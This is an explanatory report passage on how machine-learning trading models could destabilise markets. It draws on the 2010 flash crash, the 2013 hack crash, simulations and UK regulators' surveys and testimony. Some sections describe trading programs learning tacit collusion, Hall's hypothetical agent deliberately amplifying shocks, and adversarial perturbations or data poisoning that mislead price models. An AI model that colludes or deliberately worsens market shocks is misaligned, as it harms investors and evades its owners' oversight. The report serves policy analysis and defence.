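According to the two agencies, markets were already nervous when an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts, then began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the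 volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts.

The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the share market. Many market makers there paused trading or withdrew. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from what those shares and funds had been worth moments before. The E-mini began to recover after its exchange stopped trading for five seconds.

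The flash crash shows that automated traders can turn one large sale into a market-wide fall within minutes, and that market makers do withdraw. But the two agencies traced the selling to a genuine order and a fixed rule, and found no one who had calculated a small change to mislead a learned model. US authorities did later charge the London trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing E-mini futures, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed. He used an automated program to place large sell orders and keep moving them as the price changed, but the authorities did not accuse him of designing the orders to exploit the weaknesses of a learned model.

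On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share indices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once it was clear the report was false. Karppi and Crawford (2016), in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, put the temporary loss in the value of the S&P 500 at $136.5 billion.

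This time somebody supplied false data on purpose, and one message moved the whole market. The sender needed no technical knowledge of anyone's trading model. The message contained alarming news and came from a trusted source, so selling was a reasonable response for both people and programs. Karppi and Crawford caution that the speed of the event and the secrecy of trading algorithms make it hard to establish what part the algorithms played. The case resembles the invented news items in Wang and Saxena's experiments more than the tiny price changes in Nehemya's.

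### Simulated markets

Neither event shows how learning programs would behave if they dominated a market. Economists have begun to study this in simulations. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which the programs traded a new asset in each round. A few speculators received a private signal about the asset's value and decided how much to trade. Other traders bought and sold at random, and a large group of investors responded only to the price. A market maker saw the total orders and set a price, trying to keep it close to the true value without holding too much of the asset.

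If the speculators trade heavily on their signal, the price moves towards the true value and each of them earns less. They would all earn more by trading cautiously, but each could then gain by trading a little more than the others. A cartel would solve this problem by agreeing to trade cautiously. The researchers wanted to know whether programs that could not communicate would do the same.

They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how much every possible trade is worth in every situation. After each round, it updates one entry:

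new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit just made + estimated value of what follows).

The number *a* sets how quickly the program learns. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's value. At first, the programs often choose trades at random, but they increasingly choose the trade with the highest estimate.

In a wide range of simulated markets, the programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues found that this happened in one of two ways, depending on the market. Where there was little random trading and many investors responded only to the price, each program could infer from the price whether the others had held back. The programs stayed cautious while the price moved moderately but all switched to heavy trading after it moved sharply, a pattern that works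 as a threat although nobody programmed one.

In noisier markets, the programs became cautious because of a flaw in how they learn. When a heavy trade loses money through bad luck, a program lowers its estimate of that trade's profit and stops making such trades, so the estimate stays too low. It does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps making those trades and updating on the results. After many rounds, it has given up most heavy trades. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity".

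In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion" for these results, because collusion means a secret agreement and the study itself rules out any agreement or intent. The distinction matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but for market stability it matters more that separate programs can end up behaving alike without being told to, and that their behaviour made prices less informative and the market less liquid. In a less liquid market each sale moves the price further, so *m* would be higher.

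The simulations had no attacker and were not designed to produce a crash. In principle, an attacker who pushed the price far enough could make all the cautious programs switch to heavy trading at once, but the study gives no evidence on this. Real firms may also use different methods. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in its sample of high-frequency firms, though Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it.

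Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models herd, using a trading game from an earlier experiment with finance professionals. Each player receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier players did. The models relied mostly on their own hints and were less likely than the professionals to follow the crowd. The researchers could get the models to herd in situations where following others was the sensible choice by explicitly telling them to maximise their profits.

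That result is reassuring about herding caused by imitation, but traders can also herd without watching each other. If a hundred investors use copies of one model and all receive the same false report, they may make the same trade, even if each copy ignores what other traders do. The game did not test this, because it gave each player a separate hint.

### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, connected adversarial perturbations to market stability in his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He began with a well-known experiment in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda made a neural network classify it, very confidently, as a gibbon. He asked whether a tiny change in prices, caused by bad luck or a malicious trader, could turn a model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". Anyone can see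 that the altered picture still shows a panda, but a human could hardly tell whether the trading model had made an error or had found something important in the price data.

Hall then imagined two future trading programs based on neural networks. The first, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs. If Val does better than human traders, investors will move money to it and similar programs. Prices may become more accurate in normal times, but traders will respond to surprises in less varied ways. As more money follows one strategy, its profits shrink, and traders borrow more to keep up their returns. In terms of the formula above, more investors would fail together, and each would have to sell more after prices fell.

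Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders. Other funds and banks hired mathematicians to pursue similar trades, and LTCM almost collapsed after the Russian crisis of 1998. No machine-learning model was involved, so the comparison supports the concern about crowded trades made with borrowed money more than the concern about adversarial inputs.

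"Flo" predicts what other traders will do. Hall worried that it might learn that unstable markets are profitable and start making shocks worse on purpose. Hall also warned that such programs could learn to collude, citing an earlier version of the study by Dou and colleagues. Hall proposed adversarial training, limits on losses and a kill switch, and said managers should remain responsible for what their programs do.

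Hall called the speech an extended thought experiment and stressed that it described possible future programs, not anything visible in markets at the time. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but named herding among the risks to watch (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

The Bank's warnings became more frequent in 2026, as programs that can plan and act for themselves spread through finance. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In a speech on 11 November, *Principals and Agents*, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of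 liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It also warned that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks that agents in different firms that respond to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, which would leave firms and regulators less time to react. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

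The committee nevertheless considers the use of such agents in systemically important financial functions limited so far. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that humans control. About 46% had agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, Business Quarter reports. The survey covered financial services in general, so these figures do not show how many firms let agents trade.

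The Bank of England's assessment is mainly about agents that work as intended or fail by accident. Its deputy governor, Breeden, had already raised deliberate deception in a speech in October 2024. She asked whether AI models used for trading could lead to sophisticated manipulation, or to crowded trades that make markets more volatile under stress. A successful attack would need both, because the manipulation would cause the shock and the crowded trades would amplify it.

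### Reasons to doubt the danger

Sceptics can point out that firms use different data, forecast over different periods and guard their methods. To move the market, a perturbation has to work on many of their models at once, and each difference between the models makes that less likely. Hall acknowledged in 2024 that new AI models might at first make the market more diverse. Hall's intuition was that they would become more alike only later, once firms agreed on the best design.

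Other traders also have a strong reason to correct pricing errors. If misled models push a share worth €10 down to €9.80, anyone who recognises the mistake can buy it and expect to gain about 2%. The attacker must outlast these buyers, who don't need to coordinate or know much about AI. Prices recovered quickly in both 2010 and 2013, which suggests that a false signal alone cannot keep a market down for long.

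This protection is weakest when nobody can tell whether a price fall is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents may come to act on reasoning that humans cannot interpret, which could make prices harder to read. Buyers would then have more reason to wait. Brunnermeier proposes separate markets that preserve a human fallback. Even without such agents, in 2010 enough buyers returned only after many trades at absurd prices. An investor who sold at the bottom does not benefit from a quick recovery unless the exchange cancels the trade.

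Trading systems today also give learned models limited power. Hall noted that the firms AFM studied mostly used linear and logistic regression, and that some firms use deep learning only to find new signals, which they then build into simpler programs. Simple models are easier to understand and less likely to behave strangely, but Goldblum's attacks worked on linear models too. The limits that firms put around their models probably offer better protection.

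An attacker who wants to cause a crash also has easier methods. Hackers moved the whole US market in 2013 with one sentence, and a single careless sell order helped set off the 2010 crash. An adversarial perturbation takes far more preparation, has not been shown to work on any firm's real model, and may stop working when the firms next update their weights. Its main advantage is that it might leave no obvious trace. That would matter most to someone who wanted to repeat the attack for profit, but such a person would usually prefer small price movements to a crash that attracts investigators.

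Hall's speech gave no example of a market shock caused by an adversarial perturbation, and Vassilev and colleagues list no real attack on a trading system. That is some evidence against an immediate danger, because people have had the methods and a financial motive for years. The evidence would be stronger if such attacks were easy to recognise, but US agencies took almost five months to publish their full explanation of the 2010 crash, and Sarao was not charged until 2015.

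## What firms and traders understand about their models

A firm that uses machine learning may not understand its models, and even a firm that does may never have checked whether someone could cause them to produce wrong outputs. Surveys of financial firms measure how many use AI and how well they think they understand it. Nearly all the evidence on what people know about adversarial attacks comes from outside finance, and the surveys that produced it did not single out traders.

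A developer can understand a model without knowing how to attack it. The developer of the earlier model with 1,000 features could know every weight and explain every forecast, yet never have worked out which small shifts in the features would mislead it. The calculation takes seconds, but the developer may not have thought to do it.

### The Bank of England and FCA surveys

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed UK financial firms about AI four times since 2019. In the third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), they asked each firm how well it understood the AI it used, including any it had bought. Of the about 100 firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 34% claimed "complete understanding" and 46% only "partial understanding". The two authorities attributed the shortfall largely to models supplied by other companies.

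Nobody tested the firms' understanding, so these answers measure only their confidence. A firm with little expertise in neural networks might claim to understand one completely more readily than an expert firm would.

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October and this time separated in-house systems from third-party ones. According to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their in-house systems, but only 24% claimed it for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The survey received 196 responses, 105 of which covered the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

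| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Claimed understanding | 34% complete and 46% partial, for all AI together | Deep knowledge: 77% for in-house systems, 24% for third-party systems |

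A high-materiality system is one that the firm itself rates as important, for example because it affects many customers or large sums of money. There are more of these systems than in 2024, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

The 2024 figure of 34% covers everything a firm used, while the 2026 figure of 77% covers only what it built, so the table does not show that understanding more than doubled. "Deep knowledge" is also an easier claim to make than "complete understanding". The Bank and the FCA warned that differences in the surveys' respondents and scope limit direct comparison.

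The figures also give every firm the same weight. In 2026, almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all systems. The survey could therefore understate or overstate the sector's knowledge of its AI systems, depending on how well those ten firms understand theirs.

### Relying on the vendor

A vendor's assurance may be a certificate, a summary of test results or a promise in a contract. Even a sound assurance can leave out adversarial attacks, and a firm that cannot examine the model is unlikely to notice the omission. About a third of respondents in 2026 named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, and 54% said they had difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendors' models.

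This matters more for the market than for any single firm. A vendor may sell the same model to many customers, and an attack that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others if they receive the same data. As the example of ten firms showed, sharing one model makes it far more likely that most of them fail at once. The models that firms understand least may therefore be the most likely to fail together.

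The UK has begun to supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. But Wraight notes that this oversight concerns the resilience of their services, and that financial firms remain responsible for their own checks. An attacker can manipulate a model's forecasts without interrupting the cloud service it runs on.

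How far these results apply to trading is uncertain. Trading firms keep their price-prediction models secret, which suggests they build many of them in-house, so the 77% may fit trading better than the 24%. Reliance on vendors is probably a bigger problem for smaller investors and for anyone who connects a trading agent to a language model that another company runs.

### How little of the survey concerns trading

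Most of the systems in these surveys don't predict prices. In 2026, operations and IT accounted for about 31% of reported systems, and no other business area for more than 11%. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of systems. A bank that says it understands its in-house AI well may therefore be referring mainly to a coding assistant.

Of the 118 respondents in 2024, 50 were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. The other 31 were non-bank lenders, exchanges, payment companies, and investment and capital markets firms, a category that covers asset managers, wealth managers and brokers. The report does not list high-frequency trading firms separately, and even if a few of them took part, their answers would have little effect on the averages.

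The 2026 survey covered trading in its questions about AI agents. At most 9% of firms let agents place trades or perform other sensitive tasks, or planned to do so within a year. Only 2% gave their agents broad autonomy, which DIGIT describes as the ability to start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

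These answers are less reassuring than they may seem, because they probably refer to AI agents rather than to every learned model. A high-frequency firm that uses fixed rules to turn a model's forecasts into orders could truthfully report that it has no AI agents placing trades, even though an adversarial perturbation might still distort those forecasts.

### Questions that come close to security

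The 2024 report gives no results on adversarial perturbations, data poisoning or any other deliberate attack on a model. A few of its results are related, and a hurried reader could mistake them for evidence about such attacks.

Of the firms using AI, 72% monitored the "robustness and stability" of their models. That could include simulating attacks. But a firm can also call a model robust because its accuracy stays steady from month to month, or because random noise barely changes its output, and the 1,000-feature model could pass both tests.

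About 81% of the firms using AI had ways to explain their models. The most popular was feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much they contribute to a model's predictions. This helps find models that rely too heavily on one input. In the 1,000-feature model, however, every weight has the same size, so if the features vary about equally, each contributes about a thousandth of the total and none looks dangerous. The attack moves all the features together, and a ranking of individual features does not show their combined effect.

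Respondents also rated safety, security and robustness as the greatest non-regulatory constraint on adopting AI. About 19% called it a large constraint and 32% a medium one. The category is so broad that firms worried about customer data leaks would give the same answer as firms worried about deceptive orders.

In 2026, 57% of survey respondents rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to reach that level within one to three years. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, leakage testing or periodic reviews. Leakage testing presumably checks whether a system reveals confidential information, which is a different problem from false inputs. Press accounts of the survey include no results on adversarial perturbations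 or data poisoning.

### What machine-learning practitioners know

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning systems for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each one they questioned the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who in some small organisations were the same person. Two of the 28 were banks, and the paper's list of organisation types includes no trading firms.

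Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 (88%) said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28 (89%), apparently because it includes three government organisations that did not answer properly.

All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to them, but only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" compared with malware and targeted email scams. Ten organisations said data poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, while only two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has altered to make a model produce a wrong output.

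Many of the security analysts assumed that popular model-building toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks. Some organisations that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply robust models. The UK firms that relied on vendors' assurances in 2026 may be making a similar assumption.

The interviews are nearly seven years old, and awareness has probably risen since. But 22 of the 28 organisations worked in fields where security is a constant concern, such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so a more typical sample might have known even less.

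Later studies questioned individual practitioners instead of organisations. Boenisch and colleagues named theirs *"I never thought about securing my machine learning systems"*, after a participant's remark. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that almost two thirds of the practitioners in that study rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of four common kinds of attack, including evasion and poisoning. The other 76% had heard of at least one, but that does not show they knew how to test a model against it.

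Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom about seven worked in finance or insurance. In the survey, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 28.7% reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning. The second figure may be too high for practitioners in general, because the researchers recruited partly through an online community for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, and some people who declined to take part felt they did not know enough.

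The researchers also asked whether participants had ever seen someone circumvent their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described what the researchers counted as an attack on a model. Two of those five cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Other participants described stolen data or hijacked computers, or gave no details. So few clear cases could mean that attacks are rare, or that people do not recognise them. Trading firms would find attacks even harder to recognise, because their forecasts are often wrong anyway.

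Participants who thought evasion attacks were irrelevant to their work most often said that no attacker could reach the data their models use. That may be true of a hospital's scans, but a model that uses an exchange's order book takes in orders from anyone with access to the market. Others doubted that an attacker would have anything to gain, which is also less convincing in trading. A trading firm that based its view of the risk on other industries could badly underestimate it.

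Knowledge of attacks may also depend on training. In a survey for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), professionals with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. If the same held at trading firms, the people who build price-prediction models would be less alert to attacks than cybersecurity colleagues who may never see those models. But the survey had only 12 participants, and the researchers ran several tests on their answers, so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

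The study closest to finance, *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026), examines how banks use AI for a different purpose, detecting and analysing cyberattacks. It draws on interviews with four security specialists at banks and two at consultancies, and on 14 survey responses, eight from people who gave finance as their sector. Four of the 14 survey respondents reported having encountered adversarial risks directly.

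In interviews, the leader of a bank's cyber defence team said they would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against data poisoning and model manipulation. Another participant complained that nobody tells staff when a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured. The researchers concluded that the institutions did very little adversarial testing of their own AI. At least some people at banks therefore know about the danger, but they work in security and were discussing tools that detect intruders, not trading models.

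### What trading firms may know but not publish

None of these studies was designed to question traders or the people who build trading models. The Microsoft interviews and the surveys by Grosse's and Karaosman's teams included two banks and about 15 individual respondents from finance, and nothing indicates that any of them worked on price prediction. The AFM examined high-frequency trading firms, but its published findings mostly describe which models the firms use and how they use them, not what the developers know about attacks.

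Trading firms probably know more about adversarial risk than the average practitioner, because their models use data that competitors help to create, and the firms lose money when spoofing, a cruder form of manipulation related to these attacks, misleads those models. A firm that gives less weight to orders far from the best price, because such orders often disappear, has built a partial defence against some of Goldblum's attacks. Its developers might still tell a survey that they had never heard of adversarial machine learning.

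Secrecy would also hide more advanced work. A firm that tested its own model and found a weakness would have strong reason not to publish the result, because a rival could use it. A firm that had never considered the problem would publish nothing either, so the lack of published tests is weak evidence either way about whether firms run them.

Experience with spoofing also only partly prepares traders for optimised attacks. A filter for large, short-lived orders screens for patterns that human manipulators have used before. Nobody has published a test of whether a trader who has spent years watching for spoofers would notice the much smaller orders in Goldblum's experiment.

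A firm may understand the attack and still leave its model unprotected. If it knew how much adversarial retraining reduced accuracy in Nehemya's experiment, it could reasonably decide to rely on position limits instead. A survey that covered only whether firms had defences would group this firm with those that had never heard of the attack.

Surveys would be more useful if they asked what firms have done to test their models. They could ask whether anyone at the firm has tried to mislead its price-prediction models with orders that a real trader could place, how far the forecasts moved, and what trades would have followed. They could also ask whether the testers had built the model, since developers may overlook weaknesses in their own work. Firms could answer these questions confidentially and without revealing their models' weights.

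## What supervisors understand, and what they can see

To deal with an attack that misled many firms' models at once, a supervisor would need staff who understand how such an attack works, data that would reveal it, and legal power over the firms concerned. A supervisor may have one of these without the others. Jonathan Hall's 2024 speech showed that at least one senior official at the Bank of England understood adversarial perturbations, but Hall sits on a committee that monitors the whole financial system and does not inspect trading firms.

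### What officials told Parliament

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the UK's financial authorities, questioned Hall and three other officials about AI on 15 October 2025. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, said he did not expect ordinary supervisors at the FCA to examine individual models, because "they are not coders". The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the FCA would notice if a rogue piece of data got into a model. Geale did not think so. He said the FCA would look at the results instead, and if those were unexpected, the firm would have to correct them and find the cause.

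Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank of England, said that training every supervisor to interrogate an AI model would be neither realistic nor appropriate. The Bank wants enough skilled people to question a firm properly about its most important choices of models and data. When Mutton started there, most supervisors were experts in credit risk, market risk or conventional trading. Knowledge of technology has since become a much bigger part of the job.

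These answers describe generalists. The FCA and the Bank may well employ people who understand attacks on models, and a small specialist team may be a better use of money than a course for everyone. Hillier also asked about rogue data as a possible error, without mentioning a deliberate attack. But specialists can help only if a generalist realises they are needed, and a supervisor who has never heard of adversarial perturbations will probably not notice that a firm's validation report leaves them out.

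Doubts about supervisors' technical skills predate the published attacks on price-prediction models. In a 2016 survey of 424 senior executives for Baker McKenzie's *Ghosts in the Machine*, 76% said that financial regulators were not keeping pace with technology, and nearly 70% had little or no confidence that regulators understood financial technologies well enough. Some 49% also doubted that their own organisations understood the main non-legal risks of AI. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It measured executives' opinions rather than what regulators knew, and it covered financial technology in general.

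John Schindler, an associate director in the Federal Reserve's financial stability department, has described a similar shortage. According to *‘Black box’ models present challenges*, an undated article on the trade site Risk.net, he said most regulators could demand the code behind a firm's models, but few had the resources to go through it line by line.

More programmers would only partly solve this problem. The code for the earlier model with 1,000 features might be only a few ordinary lines. The model's weakness is in its weights, so a supervisor would have to test the model to find it.

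### Why they judge firms by results

The officials gave several reasons for supervising results, controls and accountability instead of models. Technology changes faster than rules, so a rule about one technique may soon be outdated. The FCA regulates around 50,000 firms and cannot examine all their models. Mutton compared AI to a bank's trading book, the assets it holds for trading. The Bank of England cannot check every position, but it can check the framework around them.

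This approach also makes a named senior manager responsible for what a model does. Geale said that "I did not understand it" would be no defence, and thought this responsibility was one reason firms were adopting AI cautiously. The FCA has taken enforcement action over high-cost, short-term loans where the lender did not adequately understand its own algorithm. But Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management of AI was inadequate.

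Results are a good guide when a model harms customers. The FCA can look at complaints, ombudsman cases and sales patterns, all of which Geale mentioned. But a firm that trades with its own money has no customers to complain. If an attacker misleads its model, the firm is the victim and may see only a loss.

Such a loss could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 trades a day, with an average profit of €1 per trade and a standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary) of €50. If the trades are independent, the firm's daily profit averages €10,000, with a standard deviation of €50 × √10,000 = €5,000. If an attacker causes 20 trades that cost the firm €100 each, the day's profit falls by €2,000, or 0.4 standard deviations. Even without an attack, profit would be at least €2,000 below average on about a third of days.

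Other comparisons would reveal more:

| Trades compared | Loss from the attack | Standard deviation | Loss ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, all trades in one day | €2,000 | €5,000 | 0.4 |
| One firm, all trades in 25 days, with an attack every day | €50,000 | €25,000 | 2.0 |
| One firm, the 200 trades in one day that followed unusual orders | €2,000 | €707 | 2.8 |
| Ten firms, all trades in one day | €20,000 | €15,800 | 1.3 |
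| Ten firms, the 2,000 trades in one day that followed unusual orders | €20,000 | €2,240 | 8.9 |

A daily attack would begin to stand out after about five weeks of trading. Even then, the firm would only know that its model had become less profitable, which also happens when markets change or rivals copy a strategy.

The firm learns much more by looking only at trades that followed unusual orders, because this leaves out 9,800 trades that the attacker did not affect. But an analyst must first decide which orders count as unusual, and one who tried 100 independent definitions would have about a one in five chance of finding at least one loss this large by luck.

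The comparison across ten firms is the most revealing, but no single firm can make it. The real figure would be lower than 8.9 because competing firms often lose money at the same time for ordinary reasons. A supervisor who knew what to look for could still discover an attack that every victim had dismissed as bad luck.

If an attack caused a crash, everyone would notice the crash, but too late to prevent the damage, and the fall in prices would not show what had caused it.

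Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, described a more technical check, in which testers compare the data that goes into a model with the data that comes out. This does not require reading code, but its value depends on who chooses the inputs. In the 1,000-feature model, a tester who shifted the features at random would need to move 750 of them in the damaging direction to produce even half of the attack's effect. That will practically never happen by chance, so the tester has to search for the damaging combination deliberately.

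Hall told the committee about such searches after Chris Coghlan, an MP who had audited complex mortgage investments in 2007, admitted that he had no idea at the time what was in the models. Hall replied that some of the firms that lost most in the financial crisis had not realised how heavily they depended on one assumption, the correlation between different mortgages. It seemed unimportant until borrowers across the US got into trouble together. Hall said that firms could now run adversarial tests, which use AI techniques to find where a model might fail.

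Accountability also works less well when the damage spreads beyond the firm. A firm that expects to lose €2,000 in an attack may reasonably decide that protection is not worth the cost, even if its selling, combined with that of nine other firms, could help cause a crash. Hall made the related point that firms recovering from cyberattacks and outages often do what is best for themselves rather than for the whole system.

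### What supervisors can see

An attack made by placing orders leaves evidence in the exchange's records, which show who placed each order and whether they cancelled it, and in the victim's logs, which show what its model received, forecast and traded. The victim usually cannot see who placed the orders, and an investigator with only the exchange's records cannot see whether the orders changed anyone's forecast. A supervisor may be the only one able to combine both kinds of evidence for ten competing firms.

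Most of what UK supervisors collect about AI is far less detailed. Mutton told the committee that the Bank learns from regular contact with the firms it supervises, its survey with the FCA, conversations with technology vendors and its own use of AI. Hall reported from the survey that the three largest providers accounted for almost 75% of cloud services, 45% of models and about 30% of data.

These figures measure how many firms share a supplier, not how many share a weakness. Firms that rent computers from the same company may run very different models, while firms with no supplier in common may use the same open-source code to calculate their features. Nehemya's team thought such shared code was why its attack transferred so well. Hall said the Bank would find it hard to monitor the spread of similar trading models but had to try.

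The Bank and the FCA also get advice from the AI Consortium, which they set up in May 2025 with about 25 members from financial firms, technology companies and universities. One of its four workshops studies how AI could spread shocks between firms. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October, members gave the example of firms that all use the same AI models to help write software and end up with very similar programs. The members were concerned about operational failures, but similar programs could also make it easier for one perturbation to mislead several firms.

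At the next meeting, members discussed shared attack surfaces, the points where an attacker can reach several systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record their view that these shared points could lead to related failures even in firms with different AI models. Some members asked whether AI creates new dangers in markets that already rely on trading algorithms. Others replied that AI can be less predictable than older programs and operate on a larger scale.

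By June, the workshop on shocks had nearly argued for comparing firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month contrast a provider's outage, whose effects could spread within minutes, with related errors that build up slowly and may show up only when someone compares firms. The workshop suggested that supervisors should ask whether the whole financial system can observe, test and contain AI systems, as well as whether each firm can use them safely.

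Members also proposed standardised incident reports and voluntary reports on AI systems' outputs. Incident reports would help only if firms recognised an attack as an incident, but in the example above each firm sees an ordinary loss. Reports on outputs could give supervisors more of the information they lack, but a trading firm would hesitate to volunteer its forecasts.

According to Baker McKenzie, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed in the mid-2010s to give itself and the Justice Department access to firms' trading algorithms. Christopher Giancarlo, one of the commissioners, objected that no other industry had to hand over its intellectual property so easily. Baker McKenzie also notes that hackers had stolen the records of 21 million federal employees, including senior members of the commission. The commission withdrew the proposal in 2020.

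Theft would be especially dangerous here, because a thief could use a firm's model to prepare a white-box attack. A regulator that kept copies of many models would also hold everything needed to find a perturbation that misled most of them.

A supervisor could instead ask each firm to report only the times at which its forecasts were most wrong and the shares involved. This would reveal little about how the firm's model works. If many firms' largest errors fell within the same second, the supervisor could ask the exchange who had placed orders just before. Most such coincidences would have innocent causes, such as surprising news, so somebody would still have to investigate them.

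### Power over the firms that trade

The Bank of England has said more in public about misled trading models than any other UK institution, but it has little direct power over the fastest traders because the FCA supervises most high-frequency firms. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to the Treasury Committee, describes five meetings about AI that the Bank held in late 2025, all with firms it supervises. The Bank hears from other firms in occasional meetings about market conditions, which those firms can presumably decline.

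The Bank's Financial Policy Committee can recommend that the Treasury change the law. Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the committee had made no such recommendation about AI because it saw no systemic risk yet. The committee could probably recommend closer supervision of trading firms if it became worried about them, but it would first need evidence from firms that mostly report to another authority.

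The Dutch AFM has used its powers more directly. It has examined how high-frequency firms use machine learning, and it planned to ask some investment firms and banks for the validation reports on their trading systems, which it can do without storing anyone's model. The reports will help against adversarial attacks only if the firms tested for them or the AFM's staff notice that the tests are missing.

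Attackers can also trade from another country, as Navinder Sarao did from London. That case shows that authorities can cooperate across borders, but it took them five years to bring charges.

The Financial Stability Board could help by encouraging its members to collect similar data. In October 2025, it published a report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities. According to Breeden, its priorities for 2026 include work with other international bodies on sound practices for financial institutions that use AI.

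### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for stress tests designed for AI and urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The MPs complained that the Treasury had held this power for more than a year without using it.

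All three authorities rejected the description, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They replied that existing rules apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. The Treasury said it supported safe adoption, but not adoption regardless of the consequences.

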